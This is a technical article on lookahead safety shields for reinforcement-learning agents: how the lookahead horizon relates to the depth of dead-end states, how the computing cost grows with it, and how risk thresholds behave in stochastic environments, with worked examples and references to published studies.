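# How far ahead a safety shield should look: lookahead horizon, computing time and missed dead ends

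## What a lookahead shield checks and what its horizon leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each decision, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward and an observation of that state. Over many rounds, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any state.

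This procedure doesn't guarantee safety. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and even a fully trained agent may pick a harmful one, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in their overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One remedy is a shield, a separate component that checks actions before they take effect and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, while others check the action it chooses and override it if necessary. This difference hardly affects how far ahead a shield should check.

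Before allowing an action, a lookahead shield simulates what could follow over a fixed number of actions, called the horizon. A longer horizon lets the shield catch dangers that begin earlier, but it takes more computing, often exponentially more.

### States, simulator and safety rule

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, so a check can start from the current state without any record of how the system got there. In a deterministic environment, every action has exactly one outcome in a given state, so a function f can replace P, where f(s, a) is the next state.

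A lookahead shield needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, but it does not need P written out. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) shielded agents that play Atari 2600 games. They used only the emulator, the software that reproduces the game console. The games' mechanics are hidden inside it, but the researchers could run it forward from any state and then roll it back.

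The last ingredient is a safety rule, which labels every state safe or unsafe. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 such rules by hand. One forbids collisions with cars in the road-crossing game Freeway, and another forbids overheating the gun in Assault. The labels come from the life counter, the score or the pixels on the screen. Each label covers only the state itself, so the frame before a crash counts as safe even if no move can prevent the crash.

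That gap is the reason for looking ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), who brought shields into reinforcement learning with *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield has to keep it out of every state from which it can no longer stop in time. Such a state is a dead end, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but every course of action from it leads to an unsafe state.

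All of this holds only relative to the model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues stress that if the simulator leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

### Computing the shield in advance or at every decision

The classical way to deal with dead ends is to find all of them before the agent starts. The algorithm begins with the set of unsafe states, adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The agent can stay safe forever in the remaining states, because each has at least one action that keeps the agent among them. The shield permits only these actions. It needs no horizon, and at run time it does little more than look up which actions are allowed.

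A current example is TempestPy, the software that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. It computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, stores the values, and consults them at each step. (A user can also give it a finite horizon; one of the examples in the paper uses 15 steps.)

The backward search becomes impractical for large state spaces because it takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. Pranger and Könighofer say that their tool works only for small state spaces, since it lists every state explicitly. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states. The 128 bytes of memory in an Atari 2600 can hold 2^1024 different patterns, a number with 309 digits. Any game reaches only a tiny fraction of these patterns, but nobody has a list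 of which ones.

Computing the shield for each decision as the agent runs avoids the problem, because the shield then examines only states within reach of the current one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a service robot driving down a corridor. The robot has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the shield can use the drive to analyse the choices that will come up there. The Atari shield does its analysis when the decision comes up. In both cases, the shield must keep computing for as long as the agent runs, and it analyses only up to a horizon.

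Some designs combine lookahead with a separate controller that keeps the system safe. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) assume that such a controller is already available and simulate N steps to find which safe action earns the most reward. A larger N still takes more computing, but a small N only reduces reward, whereas in a pure lookahead shield safety depends entirely on the horizon.

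### The bounded-safety rule

Take a deterministic environment and a horizon H, where H is the number of actions the shield simulates, counting the one it is judging. In state s, the shield allows action a₁ if there is at least one way to choose the remaining actions a₂, …, a_H such that all the states along the way are safe:

s₁ = f(s, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), …, s_H = f(s_{H−1}, a_H).

If the task ends before H actions are up, the rest of the path counts as safe. The system needs a fallback for when no action passes the test or the shield does not answer in time. When no action passes, the Atari shield keeps the agent's original choice, while Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues also mention fixed emergency actions such as braking or landing.

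Papers use different conventions for whether H includes the action being judged. Pranger and Könighofer's risk formula includes it. Giacobbe and colleagues formally define H as the number of states on a path, which allows only H − 1 actions, but they also describe their shield as simulating H steps. A difference of one step can determine whether a shield catches a given danger.

A safe path of nine actions begins with a safe path of eight, so the shield allows at H = 8 every action that it allows at H = 9. A longer horizon can therefore make the shield block more actions, but never fewer. If there is no safe path of H actions, there is no safe path of more than H actions either. So with an accurate simulator, the shield never blocks an action after which the agent could have stayed safe, but it can allow actions that it should block.

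### Whose choices need only one safe path

A shield can allow an action as long as one continuation is safe, even though the agent might well choose another, because the agent's later choices also pass through the shield. If only one continuation avoids a crash, the shield can block the others when the agent attempts them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues make the same assumption explicit in their own setting, where they rate each action as if the agent will always take the safest option from then on. They note that assuming the worst about the agent's later behaviour would give stricter guarantees but block more actions.

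Descriptions of the Atari shield differ on whether every path after an action must be safe or only one. In the introduction to their paper, Giacobbe and colleagues write that the shield picks an action "whose traces are all labelled as safe", a trace being one possible course of the game, and the published extended abstract repeats the phrase. Under their formal definition, one safe path is enough. The same is true on their conference poster, where the shield steps in when the agent's action "unavoidably leads to unsafe state within n steps". Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the Atari shield as a search for one safe path. The formal definition is the one to use, because requiring all traces to be safe would rule out too much. If a vehicle is three cells from a wall and the shield simulates nine actions,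 some sequence of later moves drives the vehicle into the wall whatever it does first, so the shield would forbid every action, even standing still.

When another agent shares the environment, the shield can't control that agent's moves, so an action is safe only if the shielded agent has a safe reply to every move the opponent could make. The shield therefore has to find a plan that covers all of those moves, rather than a single sequence of actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone, treating the wind as an adversary. In the part of the model they draw, the drone can fly north or east. From one cell beside a building, the wind can turn either move into a collision, so that cell is a dead end, even though the drone would often leave it safely.

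Treating chance as an adversary is safe but can paralyse the agent. A shield built that way blocks any action that has the slightest probability of ending badly, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that this may rule out most actions. The usual alternative is to compute a risk and compare it with a threshold δ:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · p_min(s′, H − 1), summed over all possible next states s′.

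Here p_min(s′, H − 1) is the lowest probability, under any policy, of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining H − 1 steps. The minimum corresponds to "at least one continuation" in the deterministic rule, because it assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from s′ onward while random outcomes keep their actual probabilities. The shield allows the action if the risk is at most δ.

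A shield that checks each decision against a risk threshold may still let the total risk exceed it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe a chain of four decisions, each with a harmless action and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1, under a limit of 0.1 on the total risk. At every decision, the risky action stays within the limit if the agent plays safe afterwards, so the shield allows it every time. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the total risk under a limit for every agent and never interfere with an agent that already respects the limit.

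In a stochastic environment, even a rare accident becomes nearly certain over enough steps, so a shield with a fixed threshold and a very long horizon can also block almost every action. In a deterministic environment, the only drawback of a longer horizon is more computing time.

### A cart and a one-way lane

In an invented example of this trade-off, a cart moves deterministically on an open grid surrounded by a wall, which it must not hit. It has five actions: moving in each of the four directions and waiting. The simulator takes 10 microseconds per step, and the cart must make a decision every 100 milliseconds. On this grid the cart can always wait safely, so the shield allows every move that does not immediately hit a wall, whatever the horizon.

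A one-way lane begins at one edge of the grid and slopes down to a wall. The slope is too steep for the cart to back out or stand still, so once the cart enters the lane, it will collide within 8 actions whatever it does. Braking can delay the collision until the eighth action at the latest.

Suppose the cart stands at the mouth of the lane and the agent proposes to drive in. Driving in is action 1. The cart can survive at most seven more actions, so it collides by action 9. With H = 8, the shield simulates the entry and seven further actions, finds a sequence without a collision, and lets the cart in. With H = 9, it simulates one more action, finds that every sequence contains a collision, and blocks the move. A horizon of 20 would give the same verdict as 9.

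The shield with H = 8 detects the problem one decision (100 milliseconds) later, when it is too late to avoid a collision. From the first cell of the lane, every sequence of eight actions ends in a collision, so no action passes the check, and under the Atari rule the agent keeps its own choice.

Published examples show how a shield can fail when its horizon is too short. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the problem with a robot whose two-step lookahead is enough to steer it around one vat of acid, but not to reveal that a nearby conveyor belt ends in another. In the Atari game Bowling, enforcing a rule that the ball must hit at least one pin requires a horizon of hundreds of frames, because the throw that causes a miss happens that long before it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method that too short a horizon can let the agent reach a state where every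 available action carries a high risk.

If the horizon is too long, the shield cannot finish its check in time. With n actions and a horizon of H steps, there are up to n^H paths to examine. For the cart, trying every sequence of nine actions would take the simulator many seconds, but it has only 100 milliseconds. By then the cart would have either moved on without a result or stood idle. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues give no upper limit on their shield's computing time, so they recommend it only where the agent has some alternative, such as waiting, while the analysis finishes. The cart could wait on the open grid, but not in the lane, where it keeps rolling.

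This rule makes late answers more likely when the shield needs to block an action, which is when they do the most harm. The shield can allow an action as soon as it finds one safe path, but to block one it has to rule out every continuation up to the horizon.

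## Finding how early dead ends begin

The cart's shield needed a horizon of 9 because the cart could delay its collision in the lane until the eighth action. The depth of a dead end is the largest number of actions by which the agent can delay reaching an unsafe state from there, and d is the depth of the deepest dead end in a task. It makes sense to estimate d before working out how much computing time the lookahead will take, because d determines how far the shield has to look.

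### Counting backwards from the unsafe states

If the model has few enough states to list them all, the backward search that builds a classical shield also gives the depth of each dead end. The search starts with the set of unsafe states. In each round, it adds every state whose actions all lead into the set as it stood after the previous round. The depth of a dead end is the number of the round that adds it.

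Here is a small invented example with two actions, left and right.

| State | Left leads to | Right leads to | Added in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | A | never |
| A | B | C | 3 |
| B | crash | crash | 1 |
| C | D | crash | 2 |
| D | crash | crash | 1 |

Round 1 adds B and D, where both actions crash. Round 2 adds C, because D is now in the set. Round 3 adds A, because its right action leads to C, which was not in the set until round 2. Round 4 adds nothing, because the agent can stay at Start for ever by going left, so d is 3.

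The round number equals the depth. If the algorithm adds a state in round k, at least one of that state's actions leads to a state added in round k − 1, because otherwise the algorithm would have added the first state earlier. The agent can delay the crash until action k by always taking such an action, and no other choice delays it longer.

The count should follow the longest path to an accident, not the shortest. From A, the agent can crash in two actions by going through B, but going through C and D delays the crash until the third action. When a shield with H = 3 checks the move from Start to A, it finds that the path through A, C and D has no crash within three actions, so it allows the move. With H = 4, it finds that every path ends in a crash.

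### Why d + 1 actions are enough

A shield with H = d + 1 keeps the agent safe forever if the environment is deterministic, the simulator is accurate, and the agent starts in a state that is neither unsafe nor a dead end.

To see why, suppose the shield allows an action that leads to state s₁. It has then found a path s₁, s₂, …, s_{d+1} on which every state is safe. If s₁ were a dead end, every path from it would reach an unsafe state within d actions, that is, by s_{d+1}. The path the shield found does not, so s₁ is not a dead end. There is therefore a safe path of any length from s₁, so the shield will have an action to allow at the next decision, and the same argument applies at every later step.

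A horizon of d is too short in almost every case. Each action from a dead end leads to a state of smaller depth, so the agent can enter one of the deepest dead ends only from a safe state, and a shield with H = d permits that step. The exception is a dead end that the agent can never reach, which doesn't matter for the horizon.

When the number of states is finite, d can't be larger than the number of dead ends. If the agent starts in the deepest dead end and delays the accident as long as possible, it passes through d states, counting the first, before it reaches the unsafe one. All of them are dead ends. If the agent visited one of them twice, it could repeat the actions in between forever and never have an accident, so that state would not be a dead end. The d states are therefore all different, and there are at least d dead ends. The example above has four dead ends and a depth of 3.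 In a single-file lane with no choices, the depth equals the number of dead ends.

This bound guarantees that some horizon is long enough, but it's rarely practical. For a game with a billion dead ends, it gives a horizon of a billion and one, even if every accident becomes unavoidable only three actions before it happens.

No single horizon works for all tasks, because a task can always have a longer lane. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this argument against simply lengthening the lookahead in systems that switch between an untrusted controller and a safe one. It proposes checking that the system stays within a recoverable set, a group of states from which the safe controller can keep it out of harm. One step of lookahead is then enough, but someone has to supply the set, and the resulting rule can override the untrusted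 controller more often than necessary.

### Assuming a bound in continuous spaces

Positions and speeds usually vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to work through, and the repetition argument fails because a path may never return to exactly the same state. The depth can even be unlimited. For example, a rod is balanced upright on a motor too weak to correct any tilt, and the tilt doubles with every action until the rod falls at a tilt of 1. A tilt of one thousandth leads to a fall after 10 actions, and a tilt of one millionth after 20. Any tilt is a dead end, so for every horizon, a small enough nudge leads to a fall beyond it.

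Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, rule out such cases by assumption. They suppose that there is a number H* such that every sequence of H* actions from a dead end reaches an unsafe state. The smallest number with this property is d. They remark that safety is essentially trivial in a deterministic environment with a finite list of states, so the assumption only has force elsewhere. (A simulator that stores its numbers with limited precision has finitely many states, strictly speaking, but far too many for the finite bound to be of any use.)

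Sometimes the required horizon can be calculated from physics. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car avoiding obstacles on the road, where the agent never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 5 metres per second every second stops in 4 seconds. If the agent makes ten decisions per second, that is 40 actions, and a horizon of 41 is enough. At twenty decisions per second, the same car needs a horizon of 81. The stopping time is a bound only if a stationary car is safe, which is not the case where other traffic can run into it.

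Thomas and colleagues don't use H* in a shield. They train the agent on short simulated runs in a learned model and penalise unsafe states, and the assumed bound tells them how large the penalty must be:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^{H*} − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, C is the penalty the agent receives at every step after an accident, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough if H* is 10. If H* is 500, the penalty has to exceed 151, because discounting gives very little weight to an accident that far in the future.

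In Thomas and colleagues' experiments with four simulated robots, H* was unknown. They tried runs of 5 and 10 steps, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used 10 throughout. This is reasonable tuning, but it doesn't show that the robots' dead ends are at most nine actions deep. They also give a reason not to choose a very long horizon as a precaution, which is that a learned model predicts each step from its own previous prediction, so its errors grow with every step. An exact simulator such as the Atari emulator doesn't have this problem.

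Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) later made the same assumption in *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions*. They call it finite irrecoverability and expect it to hold if the agent has reasonable control over the system and the unsafe region is well behaved. They reward the agent with one point per step until it reaches an unsafe state, so the depth of a dead end can be worked out from the best achievable score. That score is (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) from a dead end of depth k, and 1/(1 − γ) from a state where the agent can stay safe for ever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a safe state scores 100 and a dead end of depth 10 scores 9.6. A dead end of depth 500 scores 99.3, so a learned estimate would have to be very accurate to distinguish it from a safe state.

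Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, likewise assume that every dead end leads to failure within H steps. They learn an estimate of the discounted penalty for failure after each action and block the action if the estimate reaches γ^H. Setting H too low has the same effect as a short horizon in a lookahead shield. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, for example, the cut-off is 0.35, but an action that enters a dead end of depth 20 has a discounted penalty of 0.12, so the agent may take it. Their proof that the agent avoids every dead end also leaves out uncertainty.

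### Working back from recorded accidents

For many simulators, nobody can list the states or derive a bound from physics, but recorded accidents can still provide an estimate. If the simulator saves its state before every action of a test run that ends in an accident, an engineer can restore the last saved state and search for a safe continuation. If there is none, that state was a dead end, and the engineer keeps going back one action at a time until the search finds a state from which the agent could still have escaped. The shield should have blocked the action the agent took there.

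In a deterministic simulator, the engineer can find the mistake without testing every saved state. If the agent could still escape from one state, it could also have escaped from any earlier state by repeating its recorded actions up to the later one. So the engineer can test the middle state first, then keep halving the part of the run that contains the mistake. Nine tests are enough for 500 saved states.

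In a deterministic world, the search for an escape can stop when a path reaches the end of the task or returns to exactly the same state as before, because the agent is then safe. Otherwise, the engineer has to choose how many steps to search, and a dead end that takes longer than that to cause a failure will look like an escape. This search can run much further ahead than the shield's, because it doesn't have to finish before the agent acts.

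The recording alone can make the required horizon look shorter than it is, because the agent may have crashed earlier than it had to. In the small example, suppose the agent goes from Start to A, then to B, and crashes on the third action. This suggests H = 3, but the shield needs H = 4 to block the move to A. After finding the mistake, the engineer has to work forward from the dead end it led to, find the largest number of actions the agent could have lasted there, and add one.

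In their study of Atari games, Giacobbe and colleagues use a similar idea to separate easy safety rules from hard ones. They call a rule shallow if, for every violation, a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames earlier. If this holds for every possible course of the game, a horizon of 10 frames is enough, because those courses include the one that delays the violation longest. If it holds only for recorded games, the horizon may have to be longer, for the reason just given. The number of actions in 10 frames depends on how often the agent chooses. OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, repeats each action for three to five frames by default, so 10 frames correspond to two to four actions.

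Some shallow rules involve no dead ends. In Assault, the player loses a life if the gun overheats, but not firing is safe even in the last frame before it overheats. So d is 0, and a shield that simulates one action can enforce the rule. In the basketball game DoubleDunk, which penalises players for stepping out of bounds, turning round a few frames earlier would have prevented every violation.

At the other extreme, the Bowling rule needs a horizon of hundreds of frames. Giacobbe and colleagues class it as minimal, meaning that an agent must satisfy it to reach even a tenth of the human reference score. Most people would call hitting one pin easy, but a replay would have to go back through the ball's whole roll to find the mistake. An engineer can therefore learn little about the horizon a rule needs from how hard the rule is to follow.

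The largest depth found from recorded accidents is only a lower estimate of d, since it leaves out every dead end the agent never entered. A shielded agent may also visit states the unshielded one never reached, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement with the shield on.

Another way to find more dead ends is to search for them without waiting for the agent to have an accident. Tappler and colleagues (2022) did this for Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Their program tries one action after another, backs up whenever Mario dies, and continues until it finds a way through the level. Along that route, it marks the boundary states, where a shield has to intervene because at least one action leads into a region where death is certain. The search required only the ability to run the game and took a few minutes on a laptop. When trained agents took control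 at the boundary states, the least safe agent failed about 38 percent of the tests.

They designed the method to test agents, so using it to set a horizon requires care. The program abandons a state when it finds no route from there to the goal. If Mario could stand safely somewhere for ever but could not reach the goal from there, the program might treat that place as a trap, although a safety shield does not need to block it. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds that a successful route can be hard to find, and that a single route may not pass all the dangerous situations in a complex environment.

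### When outcomes depend on chance

In a stochastic environment, a dead end may have no finite depth. Suppose an agent is on a ledge where every action, including standing still, carries a 10 percent risk of falling. The agent is certain to fall eventually, but no fixed number of actions guarantees a fall. It has a 35 percent chance of lasting 10 actions and a 0.5 percent chance of lasting 50. The proof that d is finite fails here because returning to a state once no longer guarantees that the agent can keep returning to it forever.

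The proof works again if we count a state as a dead end as soon as every action *might* lead to harm. But this assumes that chance always produces the worst outcome, so the shield may block nearly everything. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a less drastic assumption, which they have not tested: once harm is likely enough, it must occur within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does. The ledge meets this condition with H = 22 and q = 0.9.

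Replay also takes longer when outcomes depend on chance, because each attempt at an action produces only one of its possible outcomes. Tappler and colleagues calculate that their program must repeat an action 22 times to have a 90 percent chance of producing an outcome that has a probability of 10 percent. An outcome with a probability of 1 percent would require 230 repetitions.

Even with a long horizon, an action that passes the check may lead to a state where no action passes. For example, a shield that tolerates a 5 percent risk allows an action with a 4 percent chance of leading to a state from which disaster is certain, and the agent will sometimes end up there. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a state stuck if it is not itself unsafe but offers no action that meets the threshold. According to the paper, the probability of reaching a stuck state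 has no general bound, so its safety proof has to assume that the shielded agent never reaches one. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead let their shield fall back on the actions closest to the safest one available.

Small risks add up over the horizon as well. If each step carries a risk p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one accident in h steps is

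1 − (1 − p)^h.

With p = 0.1 percent per step, the total risk is 1 percent over 10 steps, 9.5 percent over 100 and 63 percent over 1,000. When the risk differs from step to step, the probability of survival is the product of the factors (1 − p_t), where p_t is the risk at step t. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without environment resets, uses this product as the probability that an agent avoids states it cannot get back from. As the number of steps grows, the product approaches zero unless the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

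In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) limit their shield to a finite horizon because, they note, the probability of an accident over an infinite one is often one. A shield with a fixed risk threshold would then block every action. The relative threshold they use, which compares each action with the safest one, can instead allow too much when the horizon is long. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two routes, with risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent per step, and the shield allows anything up to twice the lowest risk. Over 100 steps, the risks are 9.5 and 63 percent, so the shield blocks the second route. Over 1,000 steps, they are 63 and nearly 100 percent, so the shield allows it.

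A shield with a finite horizon can miss dead ends. Jansen and colleagues used a ten-step horizon in Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts in a maze. With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. With four ghosts in a larger maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, ten steps are not enough to keep the player from being surrounded before the game is won. This explanation is plausible, but the mazes grew along with the number of ghosts, so the win rates alone don't show how much of the failure is due to the horizon.

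With a fixed threshold, a longer horizon also makes the shield stricter at every step. If the total risk may be at most 5 percent and is spread evenly, the risk allowed per step is

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/h).

The test allows a steady risk of about 0.85 percent per step for h = 6, but only 0.026 percent for h = 200. An agent with a steady risk of 0.1 percent per step passes at h = 51 and fails at h = 52, even though its risk per step is the same. If all the risk falls in a single step, extending the horizon past that step does not change the result.

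The threshold covers only the next h steps of a run. For example, a threshold of 5 percent over 100 steps allows a constant risk of 0.051 percent per step, which adds up to 40 percent over 1,000 steps. The total could be higher if the shield ignores the risk already taken, as Brorholt and colleagues' shield does. Heck and colleagues propose a shield that tracks the risk taken so far and allows only the safest actions once that risk exceeds the limit, but its safety guarantee is also limited.

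Anyone who compares two horizons in a stochastic task should therefore adjust the threshold too. A shield that tolerates a 5 percent risk over 6 steps would have to tolerate about 82 percent over 200 steps to allow the same constant risk per step. If the threshold stays at 5 percent, the longer horizon may prevent more accidents simply because the shield is stricter, even if it detects no additional dead ends.

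## Counting the computation behind one decision

If a task's deepest dead end has depth d, the shield needs a horizon of d + 1 and has to search that far before the agent acts. The simplest search tries every sequence of actions.

### The full lookahead tree

Suppose the agent has n actions in every state. The shield simulates each of them from the current state, then each of them again from the n resulting states, and so on up to the horizon. Drawn as branches from the current state, the results form a lookahead tree with n states on the first level, n² on the second and n^H on the last. Each state on the last level is the end of one path, so there are n^H paths. The number of simulated steps is the sum over all levels:

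n + n² + … + n^H = (n^(H+1) − n)/(n − 1).

This count assumes that the shield saves each state and can branch from it without replaying the path that led there. The cart from the first section has five actions and 100 milliseconds for each decision. Its simulator takes 10 microseconds per step.

| Horizon | Paths | Simulated steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 | 39 ms |
| 6 | 15,625 | 19,530 | 195 ms |
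| 7 | 78,125 | 97,655 | 0.98 s |
| 8 | 390,625 | 488,280 | 4.9 s |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 2,441,405 | 24 s |

The cart has time for a horizon of 5, but it needs 9 to stay out of the lane.

These figures cover all five actions the cart could take now. If the shield checks only the action the agent proposes, it needs about a fifth as many steps, so it can look one level further in about the same time. H = 6 then takes 3,906 steps, or 39 milliseconds. The shield loses this advantage if it rejects the proposal, because it then has to search the other four actions for a replacement.

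An Atari 2600 game accepts 18 actions, including doing nothing. That gives 5,832 paths at H = 3 and 1,889,568 at H = 5. But many games respond to only a few of them. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) listed the states of dozens of Atari games and kept only the actions each game uses. Freeway uses three, so its tree at H = 5 has 243 paths.

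The size of the tree depends on the number of decisions, not the length of time they cover. Laidlaw and colleagues held each action for 30 frames, or half a second, so ten decisions covered five seconds of play. With a decision every three frames, the same five seconds would need a tree a hundred levels deep. A shield could simulate less frequent decisions than the agent makes, but it would then miss any escape that needs quick changes of direction, and might block safe actions as a result.

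### How extra speed changes the horizon

If the shield has time t and each simulated step takes time τ, it can simulate B = t/τ steps. The deepest full tree it can finish has

H = log_n(B(n − 1) + n) − 1,

rounded down. For the cart, B is 10,000 and the formula gives 5.58, so the horizon is 5.

The longest horizon the shield can search therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time available. Doubling the simulator's speed or the time per decision adds log_n 2 steps to the horizon, which is 0.43 of a step with 5 actions and 0.24 with 18. Looking one step further requires a simulator 5 times as fast for the cart and 18 times as fast for an Atari game with the full set of actions. To finish the tree for H = 9 in 100 milliseconds, the cart's simulator would have to run 244 times as fast, at 41 nanoseconds per step.

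### Worst, best and average cases

The formula gives the worst case. In the best case, the first path the shield tries is safe, so the shield can allow the action after H steps. For the cart at H = 9, that takes 90 microseconds.

The Atari shield first assumes that the agent's own policy is safe and explores other paths only if the simulation shows a violation. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal while the assumption holds and exponential in the horizon otherwise. Goodall and Belardinelli call the same shield's overhead substantial even at H = 5. Both descriptions can be right because the amount of computation varies so much from one decision to the next.

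Many decisions fall in between, because a path that ends in a crash needs no further simulation. If one of the cart's five actions leads to a crash in every state, the search continues from only the other four. At H = 9 it then needs 436,905 steps instead of 2.4 million, but still takes 4.4 seconds.

A low average computing time can hide a few very slow decisions. Suppose 999 decisions in 1,000 take nine steps and the remaining one takes the full tree. The average is then 25 milliseconds, well within the cart's limit, but that one decision takes 24 seconds. It is also likely to be one where the shield needs to block an action.

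Searching in a better order can make hard decisions rarer, but it can't rule them out. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) proves this for any program that knows the environment only through a simulator. The proof uses a tree with two actions per state and a reward at one randomly chosen state on the last level. To act nearly optimally, a program has to find that state, which takes on the order of 2^H calls to the simulator. The argument also works for a shield if we replace the reward with the only path that avoids an accident. Nothing on the upper levels shows where that path is, so the shield has to try about half of the paths on average.

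### What one step costs

The time per step depends heavily on the simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues' program for listing states explored more than 20,000 state-action pairs per second in Pong, using 64 processor cores. That is about 3 milliseconds of core time per pair, roughly 300 times the cart's 10 microseconds. Each step covers 30 frames of the game, and the time includes the program's bookkeeping.

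Branching also requires copying states. The full state of the Atari emulator is 10 to 12 kilobytes. A search that follows one path at a time stores only the states along that path, about 120 kilobytes for ten steps. Storing 100 million states would take more than a terabyte, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to compress them. If restoring a state took the cart's shield 5 microseconds, the tree for H = 5 would take 59 milliseconds instead of 39.

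Running the agent's neural network can take longer than either. Suppose one run takes a millisecond. A shield that uses the network once per decision, to rank the available actions, adds only that millisecond. Following the agent's policy along a simulated path of nine steps adds 9 milliseconds. Running the network in every state of the tree for H = 5 adds 3.9 seconds, a hundred times as long as the simulation takes. An engineer should therefore measure the three computing times separately before trying to speed up the simulator.

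### Chance and other moving agents

If each action has b possible outcomes, each level of the tree has nb times as many states as the one above, and the number of paths is (nb)^H. Suppose the cart's wheels sometimes slip, so that each action has two outcomes. A horizon of 3 then takes 1,110 steps, or 11 milliseconds, and a horizon of 4 takes 11,110 steps, or 111 milliseconds, so the longest horizon that fits within the time limit drops from 5 to 3.

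Random outcomes also increase the computation needed in the best case. To show that an action is safe whatever happens, the shield has to follow at least b^H paths, where b is the number of outcomes per action. With two outcomes per action and H = 9, that is 512 paths, compared with one if every action had a single outcome.

Other agents have a similar effect. If there are k of them, each with m possible moves per step, the branching factor is n·m^k. A second cart with five moves raises it from 5 to 25, and H = 3 then takes 163 milliseconds. A third cart raises it to 125, and even H = 2 takes 158 milliseconds, so the shield can look only one action ahead.

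The tree grows more slowly if the agents rarely have a choice. In the two-player version of Snake that Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues used to test their shield, the snakes choose a direction only at crossings. A snake that passes three crossings in 17 steps, with three choices at each, has 27 possible routes, compared with 129 million if it had three choices at every step. The researchers warn that their method would probably be unusable if every state required a decision.

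They also give an upper bound on the number of states their shield has to examine:

h · l^(n_a) · l^(n_e),

where h is the horizon, l is the length of the snakes, and n_a and n_e are the numbers of decisions that the shielded snake and its opponent can reach within the horizon. Each additional snake adds another factor of this kind. For snakes of length 10 and three decisions, the factor is 1,000.

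Jansen and colleagues also found that their models were large mainly because of the number of agents. In Pac-Man, they therefore computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. The smallest maze, with one ghost, required 5,912 checks, which took 584 seconds. The largest, with four ghosts, required 269,426 checks, which took about five and a half hours. Each check took about 0.1 seconds on average in the smallest maze and 0.07 seconds in the largest, so the extra ghosts did not make individual checks slower.

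However, this shortcut can underestimate the risk. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, the risk from each ghost is calculated as if he flees toward the other. Both risks come out low, and so does the combined figure, although he is about to be caught. No horizon is long enough to correct this error, because it comes from assuming a different escape route for each ghost. The error may have contributed to the failure with four ghosts, which Jansen and colleagues attribute to the ten-step horizon.

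### Sampled trees

When an action has thousands of possible outcomes, or infinitely many, the shield can draw a few at random. This is the idea behind sparse sampling, the algorithm that Kearns and colleagues introduced. From the current state, the algorithm simulates each of the n actions C times. It does the same from each of the resulting states, and continues to depth H. It then works back from the last level, averaging over the C samples of each action and choosing the action with the best average in each state. For a shield, the quantity to average is the risk:

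risk_h(s) = the lowest value, over all actions, of (1/C) · [risk_{h−1}(s₁) + … + risk_{h−1}(s_C)].

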